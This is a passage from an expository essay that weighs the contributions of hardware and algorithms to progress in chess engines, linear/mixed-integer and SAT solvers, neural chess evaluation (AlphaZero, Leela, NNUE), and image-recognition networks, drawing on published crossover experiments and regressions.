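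Rebel shows how large the effect can be with real programs. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 needed 800 times less computing power to match Rebel on a modern computer. To match Stockfish 13, Rebel would have to gain 941 rating points. When it moved to the modern computer, it gained 36 to 53 points per doubling of computing power, depending on the correction to its old rating. Even if that rate never fell, Rebel would need 18 to 26 more doublings, or between 200,000 and 80 million times as much computing power.

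Erdil and Besiroglu describe the same problem in image recognition. Older methods can reach an easy target with some extra computing power, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. With a hard target, better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

One reply to Christiano put the idea into a formula. Leaving out constants, suppose that

rating = log(log(computing power)) + t

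where t is time and stands for steady progress in software. If computing power grows exponentially, as e^t, its logarithm is t and the rating is log(t) + t. The yearly gain from hardware is then 1/t, which keeps shrinking, while the gain from software stays at 1. Hardware dominates at first and software later. The formula is only a guess at the shape of the curve, but it would explain why studies of recent decades tend to find a larger role for software than Moravec did for the years up to 1997.

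The right target depends on the question. Christiano asked how far ahead a project would be with twenty years of software progress that its rivals lacked. The old target suits that question and gives a saving of about 50-fold. He added that the software gain would be much larger with Deep Blue as the old program. In a three-minute move, Deep Blue examined 36 billion positions, over 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needed to reach Kasparov's level in Hippke's table. The modern target is better for explaining what made today's programs possible.

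### What it means to explain 88% of the variation

Thompson and colleagues gave hardware much more credit. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in the chess ratings they studied, and they attribute the other 12% to everything else, such as algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

But when several factors rise together, the share of variation that one factor explains does not measure its share of progress. Suppose computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds 10 points, while better software adds another 30 points a year. Ratings then rise by exactly 40 points with every doubling. A regression of ratings on the calendar year would explain 100% of the variation. So would a regression on computing power, which would show a gain of 40 points per doubling although hardware caused only a quarter of the progress.

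Hardware's share of progress depends on how many rating points computing power adds by itself. In the same data, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase. The historical estimate is 242 points per tenfold increase, so hardware would account for 34 points a year, or 90% of the total. The stricter test gives 93 points per tenfold increase, so hardware would account for 13 points a year, or 35%, though the uncertainty in that estimate allows any share from zero to about three quarters. Computing power explained only 3% of the variation in the stricter test. For the board game Go, the same test lowered the estimate only from 246 points to 209.

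Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation of the regression with other evidence. They argue that engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more computing power improved the results, as Ken Thompson did with Belle. They also point out that the owners of these systems bought increasingly expensive computers even as each unit of computing power became cheaper, and would hardly have done so without expecting better performance. They make an exception for chess after 1997, when spending on chess computers fell and programmers had less reason to prove that extra power was worth its price.

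This is good evidence that more computing power improves play, as Hippke's experiments also show. It does not show by how much, because the 242 points include some software gains. With its software unchanged, Rebel gained 274 to 403 points from a 200-fold increase in computing power, or about 120 to 175 points per tenfold increase.

### A fixed clock speed

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, a 2022 study by Tom Adamczewski compared chess programs at a fixed processor clock speed. It found that hardware had been about twice as important as software in the history of computer chess, which gives hardware about two thirds of the credit.

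If newer processors did more work in each clock cycle or had more cores, the method, which fixes only clock speed, would count those gains as software, and hardware's true share would be even higher. A long history also includes the early years, when computers were slow and each doubling of speed added the most points. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions covers only 2013 to 2021, when each doubling added far fewer.

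The table gives the results with the corrections above.

| Source | Method | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | New program slowed to Kasparov's level | Program of 2016, computer of 1997 | Software lead of about ten years |
| Hippke, Stockfish 3 and 13 | Old program given more computing power | 2013–2021 | Hardware 23–33% of rating points, 38% of doublings |
| Hippke, Rebel 6.0 | Old program on a modern computer | Mid-1990s to 2021 | Hardware 23–30% of rating points |
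| Christiano, 1995 target | Computing power needed to match Fritz | 1995 to the 2010s | Hardware over 1,000-fold, software about 50-fold |
| Christiano, modern target | Computing power needed to match Stockfish 8 | 1995 to the 2010s | Software much more important |
| Thompson and colleagues | Regression of ratings on positions per second | 1957–2019 | Hardware 35–90% of the yearly rise, depending on the estimate |
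| Adamczewski | Programs compared at a fixed clock speed | History of computer chess | Hardware about two thirds |

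## 2002–2022: the same test for optimisation and logic solvers

A linear-programming solver finds the best plan under a set of limits. For example, it can find the most profitable mix of products that a factory's labour and materials allow, where the profit and each limit are weighted sums of the quantities produced. A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It first solves the problem without that requirement. If the best plan calls for 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one with at most 3 trucks and one with at least 4, and repeats the process on each. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far, much as alpha-beta search skips moves. A SAT solver also searches a tree. It guesses whether a statement is true or false, works out the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

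All three can be scored by solving time. This makes it easier to separate the gains from hardware and algorithms than it is with Elo ratings, which require an assumption about how many rating points a doubling of speed adds. If a new computer runs the old program 20 times as fast, and the new program is 50 times as fast as the old one on the same computer, the total speedup is 1,000-fold, provided that neither gain depends on the other.

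### Linear programming from 1988 to 2004

The best-known figures come from Robert Bixby, who helped create two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at solving linear programs, while computers became 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup is a factor of about 5.3 million, or 22.3 doublings, of which algorithms account for 11.7 (52%).

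In the mid-1980s, many experts thought the simplex algorithm, the standard method since 1947, had little room left for improvement. Narendra Karmarkar published a rival method in 1984, and the competition led to rapid progress in both. After 2004, according to Bixby, the standard algorithms hardly improved, so a study of the next eight years would have attributed nearly all the speedup to hardware.

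The German mathematician Martin Grötschel gave a more dramatic example. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, made it famous. As *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) quotes the example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) attributes a factor of about 1,000 of this speedup to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

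*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), a set of slides, gives the times three versions of CPLEX took to solve a production-planning problem with 1.6 million variables on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The software gain of about 43,500-fold was therefore measured, but nobody timed the problem on a 1988 computer. The 82-year figure appears to be 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000.

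Grace thought the example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". The software gain on this one problem was 13 times Bixby's average gain over almost the same period, which supports this suspicion.

### Old and new solvers on a modern PC

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) tried to run a crossover experiment like those in chess. They had an 870 MHz Pentium III PC, a modern eight-core PC, and solvers from both periods.

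To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues needed a program that had not changed. They used a part of CPLEX that took exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. On 16 problems, it averaged 1,146 seconds on the old PC and 56 seconds on the new one, a factor of about 20. Both versions were equally fast on the new PC. When other work kept the new PC's remaining cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds and the hardware gain fell below tenfold.

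To measure the software gain, they ran the solvers on the new PC and took each period's best time on every problem. The table gives the speeds relative to old solvers on the old PC.

| Solvers | Old PC | New PC |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2001 | 1 | 20 |
| From about 2020, linear programs | Would not run | About 180 |
| From about 2020, mixed-integer programs | Would not run | About 1,000 |

Better software therefore made solvers about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Counted in doublings of speed, software accounts for 42% of the progress on linear programs and 57% on mixed-integer programs.

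Without the missing entries, nobody can tell whether the new solvers depend on new hardware, though they probably do to some extent. The new solvers could use all eight cores, while most of the old ones used only one. The study counts any benefit from the extra cores as a software gain, although the old PC had no extra cores. Bixby claims in his slides that today's software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on today's machine by a factor of about 400. This figure also looks calculated rather than measured, since Koch and colleagues found no current solver that would run even on a PC from around 2001.

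The speedup also varied widely between problems. For nine mixed-integer problems that Koch and colleagues timed with old solvers on the old PC and new solvers on the new one, the total speedup ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. The largest was for a problem whose solution time fell from 32 hours to under three seconds. The old solver examined 28,354 branches of the search tree, while the new one solved the problem without branching.

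### Problems that the old solvers cannot finish

A speedup is a ratio of two times, so it can't be calculated when the old solver never finishes. The factor of 9 for linear programs covers 56 of 60 test problems, but the factor of 50 for mixed-integer programs covers only 105 of 339. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in the newest mixed-integer set within 24 hours, even on the modern PC. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149 problems.

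Testers often count an unsolved problem as though the solver had finished exactly at the time limit, or they multiply the limit by a penalty. Koch and colleagues show what this does to the speedup on the same 240 problems:

| Time counted for an unsolved problem | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

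The software gain can thus be 37 or 8,125, depending on two arbitrary choices. Leaving out the unsolved problems gives a factor of 50, but excludes the problems on which software improved most. Koch and colleagues therefore report both the factor of 50 and the 62% of problems that only the new solvers could finish. These figures may still overstate the improvement somewhat, because developers had tuned the new solvers on these test sets and the study left out problems that the new solvers could not solve within six hours.

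Unsolved problems also explain why two estimates of CPLEX's speedup differ so much. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions released since 1991 on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the average speedups from each version to the next, which gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. Andrea Lodi, whose figures Koch and colleagues cite, compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speedup of 67.9 times.

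A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two problems and three versions of a solver:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hard problem | Unsolved | Unsolved | 300 seconds |

Bixby left a problem out of a comparison if neither version solved it, so multiplying the speedups between successive versions can overstate the total. Suppose there are two problems, one easy and one hard, and only version 3 solves the hard one. From version 1 to version 2, only the easy problem counts, and the speedup is 10. From version 2 to version 3, the speedup is 1 on the easy problem and 30,000 / 300 = 100 on the hard one, for a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speedup of 100. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives speedups of 10 and 100, with a geometric mean of about 32.

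The true factor is unknown, but Lodi's direct figure is probably too low, since the first version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit and might have needed years for some of the others. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) likewise considers estimates like Bixby's conservative, because time limits make weak solvers look better than they are, but it adds that Bixby ran a solver company and had an incentive to show large gains.

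Faster computers would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours to solve, so a computer twelve times as fast would have solved just 14 more within a two-hour limit. Koch and colleagues conclude that mixed-integer problems nearly always first become solvable through better algorithms, and that faster computers then help to shorten the solving time. Very large linear programs are an exception because they may not fit in memory. One published in 2008, with 29 million variables, needed about 256 gigabytes, which few computers had at the time.

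### SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled all four cells. They collected old computers from friends and colleagues, chose a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and compared it with a 2019 machine. Each solver ran on a single core, with 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Counting solved problems avoids the trouble with speedup factors, because an unsolved problem scores zero.

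| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new one by 94 to 80. The two sides tie at 124 if every problem finished by at least one of the three solvers is counted. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that the two were equally important.

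The new computer added 27 problems with the old solvers and 97 with the new ones. The new solvers added 41 problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Of the total gain of 138 problems, 27 needed only the new hardware and 41 needed only the new software. The remaining 70, about half, required both. Averaging the smaller and larger gains for each credits hardware with 45% of the total and software with 55%, but this is a convention for dividing a joint gain.

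Some of these solvers are scale-adapted software. On the 1999 computer, Grasp solved nearly twice as many problems as siege, but on the 2019 computer siege solved more. MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best solver on the new computer but barely beat the 23-year-old Grasp on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's data structures and settings suit modern hardware.

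Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to illustrate different periods. One used plain backtracking, the standard method of the early 1990s. Another used clause learning, which records the cause of each contradiction as a new rule so that the solver does not repeat the mistake. Plain backtracking solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The faster computer did not help plain backtracking until the researchers added a program that simplified each problem first. It then solved 45 problems on the new computer.

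The result depends on which old solvers are included. Fichte and colleagues left out three others from around the same time because none could solve even 20 problems on the new computer. Including them would have made the software gain larger. The test problems had to be small enough for the old machine. The new solvers finished nearly all of them on the new machine, so harder problems might have shown a larger combined gain from hardware and software.

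### Progress across 113 families of algorithms

Researchers tend to study fields where progress has been impressive. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) criticised PCAST for generalising from linear solvers and looked for a broader sample. They took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. A family is a set of methods for the same task, such as sorting a list. They used more than 1,137 research papers to work out how the worst-case number of steps had fallen.

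The size of the gain depends on the size of the problem, n. If a new algorithm needs n × log₂ n steps instead of n², it saves a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand, 50,000 when n is a million and 33 million when n is a billion. Sherry and Thompson compared the yearly gains with a standard measure of processor performance:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
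|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, which no realistic improvement in hardware could have matched. In these families, the old method's work typically grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and the new method's work grew much more slowly.

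These results leave out much of the progress described above. The study covers only exact methods, so it excludes edge detection, and it counts a change from one exponential growth rate to a lower one as no improvement. By that rule, even alpha-beta search and clause learning would count as no improvement. Some families that show no improvement in the study may therefore have improved a great deal on the problems people solve in practice.

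### Is "software equals hardware" a general rule?

Software's average share of the improvement was between 42% and 57% for each of linear, mixed-integer and SAT solvers. This matches or slightly exceeds Grace's finding that software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. But these shares are counted in doublings, which makes unequal speedups look similar. In Grötschel's example, the speedup from algorithms was 43 times the speedup from processors, yet algorithms account for only 61% of the doublings.

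The rule fairly summarises a few fields where many people worked for decades on problems of practical value. It is a poor guide to other fields, since Sherry and Thompson found that algorithm families tend to improve either hardly at all or much faster than hardware, with fewer in between. It also fails within a field when the period or the problem changes, as it did for linear programming after 2004.

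*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the rough match may arise because faster computers let researchers test more ideas, as Moravec had argued in 1976. If so, algorithms that cannot use several processors at once should have improved more slowly after single processors stopped getting much faster. The simplex algorithm fits this prediction, because programmers had little success running it on several cores and its progress stalled after 2004. The largest single gain in Bixby's mixed-integer tests fits the explanation less well. CPLEX became ten times faster in 1998, when its programmers added ideas from thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored.

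## 2017–2026: neural networks inside chess engines

The solver tests measured how long a program took to run, but not the computing power that programmers had used beforehand. That omission matters much more for neural networks, because training one can take far more computing power than playing a game, and rating lists count only the power used during play. Dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms in chess therefore became harder in 2017, when a program that had taught itself the game beat Stockfish.

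### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero used neither a handwritten evaluation function nor alpha-beta search.

AlphaZero has a convolutional network, like the programs that had transformed image recognition. The network receives the position as 119 grids of eight by eight numbers, much like a small image with 119 colours. It returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). These guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time:

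1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network gives that position a value and a probability for each move.
3. The program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path.
4. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In simplified form, a move's priority in the first step is

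average value + probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose the program has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.6, while B has 0.05 and 0.3. A's priority is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17 and B's is 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.19, so the program tries B next. This way, it tries good moves often but still checks the others occasionally.

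Averaging also limits the damage from the network's mistakes. If ten moves lead to equal positions and the network wrongly scores one of them at +0.5, minimax picks that move and returns +0.5, while the average of the ten scores is only +0.05. Silver and colleagues suggest this is one reason their search works well with a neural network.

In training, AlphaZero examined about 800 positions for each move. After each game, the training program adjusted the network's position values towards the game's result and its move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured. A search usually produces better moves than the network does alone, so the network gradually learned to predict the search's choices, and later searches started from better predictions.

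Training AlphaZero took nine hours and 44 million games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. For matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. That machine would have taken about 15 months to play all the training games.

### Two matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. The forum user Pineta reposted a comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Romstad pointed out that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, which its programmers had put much work into enabling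 it to do. According to The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), AlphaZero was better suited to such a limit.

Stockfish also had only one gigabyte for its transposition table. A participant in the forum discussion *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that, at 70 million positions per second and 10 bytes per entry, the program would overwrite the whole table about once a second. The table would then be nearly useless in a one-minute search.

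DeepMind held a longer match of 1,000 games under conditions closer to those of a championship (*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*). Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the result in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
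| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, which chance would not easily explain. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the lead, although longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws. But AlphaZero was still clearly stronger. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, in which it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

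AlphaZero searched fewer positions than Stockfish but did not necessarily use less computing power, because it did far more arithmetic on each position. It ran on chips designed for that work. DeepMind (2018) describes one of these chips, a TPU, as about as fast as a high-end graphics card at running a network, but warns that the designs are not directly comparable. Stockfish could not use such chips, so the match could not test both programs on equal hardware.

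### Leela Chess Zero on slow and fast machines

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same principles. It beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019 and again in 2020. In the 2020 final, Leela ran on four graphics cards and Stockfish on 88 processor cores.

In Hippke's test on a slow processor, Leela needed only about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, but *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that some older machines might not be able to run a large network at all. In a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Hippke added that Leela gained slightly more than traditional programs from extra computing power and lost more when it had less. This fits the definition of scale-adapted software.

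### How NNUE works

Programmers had tried neural evaluation functions in alpha-beta programs since the 1990s. NeuroChess, an early one, won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess. Later programs reached master and grandmaster strength, but Silver and colleagues note that none could compete with handwritten functions, which were much faster.

NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network", solved the speed problem. It came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its first layer is very large, but a move changes so little of the input that the program can update the layer's output instead of recalculating it.

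In the first version of Stockfish's neural network, each input represents a combination of one side's king position, another piece and that piece's square. With 64 king squares, ten kinds of piece and 64 squares for the piece, each side has 40,960 inputs. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. At most 30 inputs per side are 1, because the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

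The first layer has 256 units for each side, and each unit adds up its weights for the inputs that are 1. The program handles a move as follows:

1. It subtracts the weights for the moving piece on its old square and adds those for its new square.
2. If the move is a capture, it also subtracts the weights for the captured piece.
3. If a king moves, all of that side's inputs change, so it adds up that side's weights again.
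4. Three small layers turn the 512 sums into a single score.
5. When the search takes the move back, the program returns to the sums it had saved before the move.

For example, suppose three of the sums are 12, −5 and 8. A knight moves from g1, where its weights are 3, −2 and 1, to f3, where they are 5, 1 and −4. The new sums are

12 − 3 + 5 = 14, −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 and 8 − 1 − 4 = 3

Multiplying every input by its weights would take about 21 million multiplications for both sides. Skipping the inputs that are zero leaves at most 15,360 additions, and updating the sums after an ordinary move takes only 1,024 additions and subtractions. The later layers need about 17,000 multiplications, but a modern processor can do many of them at once because the numbers are small integers.

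This method suits alpha-beta search because the program usually makes or takes back one move at a time, so successive positions differ little. Graphics processors work best when they evaluate many positions together, but in alpha-beta search the score of one position often determines whether the program must examine the next, so it is hard to collect a large batch without wasting work. An ordinary processor can evaluate each position as it comes up.

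### Stockfish since 2020

Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about half as many positions per second as the old one. It was still stronger, because its better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two large tests. On one thread with ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the network added 93 points in 60,000 games. With eight threads and twice the time, it added 89 points in 40,000 games. The gain was almost the same with sixteen times as much computing power. NNUE did not behave like scale-adapted software, at least over this range, although neither test used an old computer.

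Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the network and other improvements put Stockfish 12 about 130 points ahead of Stockfish 11. At first the program used its handwritten function for positions where one side was far ahead in material. *Stockfish NNUE* says that this made the program up to 10% faster and added 20 points. As the networks improved, the handwritten function became less useful. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, says that it was about 250 points weaker than the network by the time the programmers removed it in August 2023.

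Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 rating points over version 15, Stockfish 17 up to 46 over version 16, and Stockfish 18 up to 46 over version 17. The latest release, Stockfish 19 (September 2026), gained up to 44 over version 18. These figures come from matches between versions of the same program, which tend to overstate improvement. In November 2026 CCRL rated Stockfish at about 3650, slightly above the 3600 ceiling that Felten cited in 2018, though ratings from different pools are only roughly comparable.

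The project also reports that Stockfish 17 can analyse a game at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 on the same computer, with about the same quality. A sixfold gain is about 2.6 doublings in roughly three years.

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won Season 29 of the championship in April 2026. It beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 to 41 for its twelfth title in a row.

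### Computing power spent before the game

Part of a newer Stockfish version's strength comes from other computers, but the usual method, which plays two versions on the same computer, counts the whole difference as a software gain. Stockfish's first networks learned from the program's own evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish can run on a phone, but its recent networks learned from Leela, a program built for graphics processors. The networks in Stockfish 18 learned from over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and those in Stockfish 19 from hundreds of billions.

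Testing also takes computing time. If games last about 60 moves for each side, the two NNUE tests of August 2020 used about 260 days of processor-core time to measure a single change.

Christiano avoided the neural versions of Stockfish because, he warned, counting knowledge that came from large computers could greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

Experiments could measure the effect by varying the computer used for training as well as the one used for play. If a network added 90 points on an ordinary computer, but the same kind of network trained with the computing power of 2005 added only 30, the other 60 points would depend on newer training hardware. In a match played on one computer, all 90 would be counted as a software gain. None of the crossover chess experiments described earlier varied the training computer.

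### Trading training for search

In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well using about one fifteenth as much computing power during a game, down to a minimum of one position evaluated per move.

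The better choice depends on how much people use the program. Let T be the original cost of training and P the total cost of all the games it will ever play. Ten times as much training saves computing power overall if

10T + P/15 < T + P

which means that P must be more than about 9.6 times T. Extra training is wasteful for a program that plays one match, but worthwhile for one that runs on thousands of computers for years. The exact numbers may differ in chess, since Jones used small Hex boards.

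Some networks play well without search. A commenter on Christiano's post cited the Go program KataGo, which reached a rating of about 2300 on a Go server running on one processor core and examining a single line per move. Programs without neural networks could not reach that level even on large computer clusters.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of each legal move. The network simply played the move with the highest predicted score. In fast online games it reached a rating of 2895 against people, but only about 2300 against other programs.

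The network did no search during play, but it was trained on the results of Stockfish's searches. Stockfish had spent a twentieth of a second on each of about 15 billion moves, a total of about 24 years on one processor core.

### An algorithmic advance or a hardware gain?

The same commenter argued that neural networks had made Go and chess programs stronger mainly because new hardware made them practical. The underlying methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, were already old. Thorsten Czub similarly said in the 2025 forum discussion by Blass and colleagues that graphics processors had made a new approach possible and that even NNUE was a side effect of Leela's use of them.

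Another participant, Jef Kaan, called NNUE an algorithmic jump. Kaan thought better hardware had made such innovations easier, but that the innovations themselves, including the method behind AlphaZero and Leela, were software.

The case for the importance of hardware is strongest for AlphaZero. It needed thousands of specialized chips to train in nine hours and four more to play at full strength, much as AlexNet had depended on graphics processors. On only the four chips used for play, each training run would have taken over a year, leaving little room for trial and error.

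It is weaker for NNUE. The first network's weights took up about 20 megabytes, which a home computer of 2005 could easily hold. Evaluating 100 million training positions for a tenth of a second each would take 116 days on one modern core, or about 39 days on 30 computers a tenth as fast. A determined group could probably have trained a useful NNUE network years earlier if it had known the method, so there was some hardware overhang. The much larger training sets behind recent versions would have been out of reach.

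### What alpha-beta search still contributes

Stockfish had improved greatly before it adopted a neural network. In an earlier part of the discussion by Blass and colleagues, Ronald de Man cited a test on a single computer between an April 2020 version and Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005. Stockfish won easily even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time, which implies a software gain of more than ten doublings in 15 years. De Man estimated that a single processor core had sped up less than tenfold over the same period, or about three doublings. Christopher Whittington replied that much of the software progress had depended on larger memories and faster machines. De Man agreed that hardware had helped, especially by letting programmers test changes in many fast games, but pointed out that the 2020 program would also run well on a 2005 computer.

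NNUE replaced only the evaluation function. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search with null-move pruning, late-move reductions and a transposition table. The search corrects many of the network's mistakes by playing out the captures and threats that a single evaluation can misjudge. Extra speed also lets the engine search deeper, as it did in Belle. On the largest computers, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second, more than 8,000 times as many as AlphaZero did in 2018.

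This combination has been more successful in championships than AlphaZero's kind of search. Leela was the runner-up in ten of the eleven TCEC seasons from mid-2020 to 2025. In 2026 it did not reach the final, and Reckless, which took its place, also combines alpha-beta search with NNUE. The engines do not compete on equal hardware, because Leela uses graphics cards.

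## 2020–2026: dividing progress in image recognition among computing power, data and algorithms

Image-recognition networks are harder to compare across time than chess programs or solvers. They need training before use, and they improve with more training images as well as more computing power, so researchers must separate three contributions instead of two. Since 2020, some researchers have retrained old and new networks to the same accuracy and compared the computation required, while others have fitted formulas to the published results of many networks. Researchers later applied similar methods to language models and found evidence that the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs.

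### Matching AlexNet with less work

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of the AI company OpenAI asked how little computing power later networks needed to match AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. They retrained published networks on ImageNet and noted when each one equalled their copy of AlexNet, which had the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They measured the computing power for each training run as

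operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

The table shows how many times less work three of the networks needed than AlexNet.

| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much work per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes.

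The 44-fold saving means the computing power required halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years) would have given an 11-fold gain. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain from algorithms and hardware.

The figure of 44 depends on some details of the test. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) smoothly instead of in sudden steps. This often increased the measured saving two- to fourfold without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

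But the method also leaves out some progress. It starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. It also measures operations rather than money, so it misses savings from cheaper cloud computing and from code that kept the processors busier. In a public competition, these helped cut the cost of training a network to a higher accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184.

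### Faster chips or more chips?

Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law would have produced only about an eightfold increase in that time, so most of the growth came from spending more and running more chips in parallel.

Algorithms improved 25-fold by their measure in the same period, or 4.6 doublings. That is 61% of the total when combined with the three doublings from Moore's law, but only 20% when combined with all 18 doublings of computing power in the largest runs. The chess tests mostly compared typical home computers of different years, so their hardware gains came mainly from better chips. In studies of neural networks, "computing power" usually also includes the extra chips that companies bought.

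### A formula for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the published results of 124 image-recognition networks. They left out retrained copies of old networks, which might benefit from newer software. Their measure of accuracy was the share of ImageNet test images for which a network's first guess was right. Apart from random error, the formula is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

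C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computing power)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

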